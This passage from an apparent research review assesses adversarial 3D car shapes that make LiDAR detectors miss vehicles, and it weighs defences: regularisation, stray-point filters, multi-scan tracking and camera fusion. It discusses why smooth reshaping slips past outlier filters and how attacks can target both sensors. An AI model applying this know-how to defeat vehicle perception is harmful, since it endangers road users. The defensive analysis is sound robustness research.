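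| Chamfer attack, a separate change for each car | 99.8 | 40.5 | 24.7 |
| Full method | 63.4 | 44.6 | 30.4 |

Lehner and colleagues explain that a deformation that hides nearly every car usually makes the cars unrecognisable, so a detector learns little from them. Consistent with this, raising the limit from 30 to 60 cm increased the share of lost cars to 87.1% but lowered AP on KITTI by 1.7%.

The Waymo result looks fragile, though. Every partial version of the method scored between 40.3 and 41.6, including versions that differed from the full method only in using 1 or 360 orientation ranges instead of 12. If the team chose 12 because it did best on Waymo, the gain there partly results from that choice. The improvement on rare damaged cars is more convincing, because versions with fewer constraints also showed it.

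The shape with the lowest score isn't necessarily the one to train on. A SHIFT3D search keeps only that shape, but an engineer could change the program to save some of the earlier, moderately difficult ones and train on those. It would be useful to compare these cars with 3D-VField's deformations on the public CrashD dataset, but no one seems to have done so.

### Newer defences and filters

Recent work on robustness to altered point clouds is still mostly about classifiers. Alonso, Li and Li (2026), in *Beyond Defenses*, add a term to the training loss that penalises a network for changing its answer when the object's geometry has hardly changed. They call this manifold-aligned regularisation. For a point cloud X and a slightly rotated and jittered copy X′, the term is

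D(f(X), f(X′)) / (|Φ(X) − Φ(X′)|² + ε)

where D measures how much the predicted labels differ, Φ describes local geometry such as curvature, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The network also receives the description Φ as input, as 17 extra numbers per point.

This raised accuracy under attack by an average of 20 percentage points on clean computer models of objects, but by only 8.8 on scans of real objects, across five classifiers and eight attacks. All the attacks moved, added or deleted points on single objects, and none of the networks was a detector.

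The method may also be poorly suited to adversarial shapes. It is meant to keep the output stable when the geometry stays the same, but a lower roof or a shorter body changes the geometry, which increases the denominator and reduces the penalty.

Alonso and colleagues also tested a filter that removes stray points. It deletes a point if the average distance to its two nearest neighbours is unusually large for the cloud. After an attack that added 100 points, the filter raised the accuracy of the PointNet classifier from 11.6% to 81.3%. After an attack that deleted 100 important points, accuracy was 87.9% without the filter and 87.3% with it, because the deletions had left no stray points to remove.

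Such a filter should do little against a smooth solid object. Suppose the points on a car door are 7 cm apart and the filter deletes any point whose neighbours are more than 12 cm away on average. It would delete a false point floating 30 cm in front of the door, but if a search reshapes the door smoothly, the points on it are still about 7 cm apart and the filter keeps them all. This is an inference from how the filter works, as no one appears to have tested one on an adversarial car shape.

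The filter could even do harm in a street scan, because LiDAR points spread out with distance. A limit that suits a car at 20 m might remove most of the points on an ordinary car at 50 m.

### More scans, more angles and a camera

A vehicle gets many chances to detect the same car, but the car's shape is the same in every scan, so the misses are not independent. If a detector missed such cars in 80% of scans, the chance of missing one ten times in a row would be 11% if the misses were independent, and 80% if the detector either always missed a given car or always found it.

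*ADV3D* provides the best evidence on this because it averages its results over 5 seconds of driving, or about 50 scans. Both of its driving systems combine several LiDARs, and the first uses a network designed to track objects over time. The closed-loop shapes still lowered that system's AP by about 8 points. In one scenario where the other drivers reacted to events instead of following their recorded paths, AP also fell, from 98.7 to 52.1, and jerk doubled. Since *ADV3D* didn't test the same system without tracking, we can't tell how many misses the tracking prevented.

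Several LiDARs on one vehicle scan an object from similar angles. For two sensors 2 m apart, the angles to a car 30 m ahead differ by only about 4°. A second vehicle can help much more because it can scan the car from a different direction. The car that Liu and colleagues altered to be missed from behind was still detected in most frames from other directions, though a shape optimised from all sides might be detectable from fewer angles.

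A camera should help detect a reshaped car with ordinary paint, but neither SHIFT3D nor Adv3D tested cameras. Combining camera and LiDAR data in one network doesn't guarantee protection. In the traffic-cone tests by Cui and colleagues, altered LiDAR points lowered the scores of both fusion detectors even when the camera images were normal. A separate camera detector that can trigger braking on its own would avoid this problem but cause more false alarms.

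An attacker can also optimise an object against both sensors, and Chen and colleagues cite a 2021 attack that did this. An unusual car that appears in traffic by chance hasn't been optimised to fool either sensor, so a camera will probably protect better against accidental failures than against deliberate ones.
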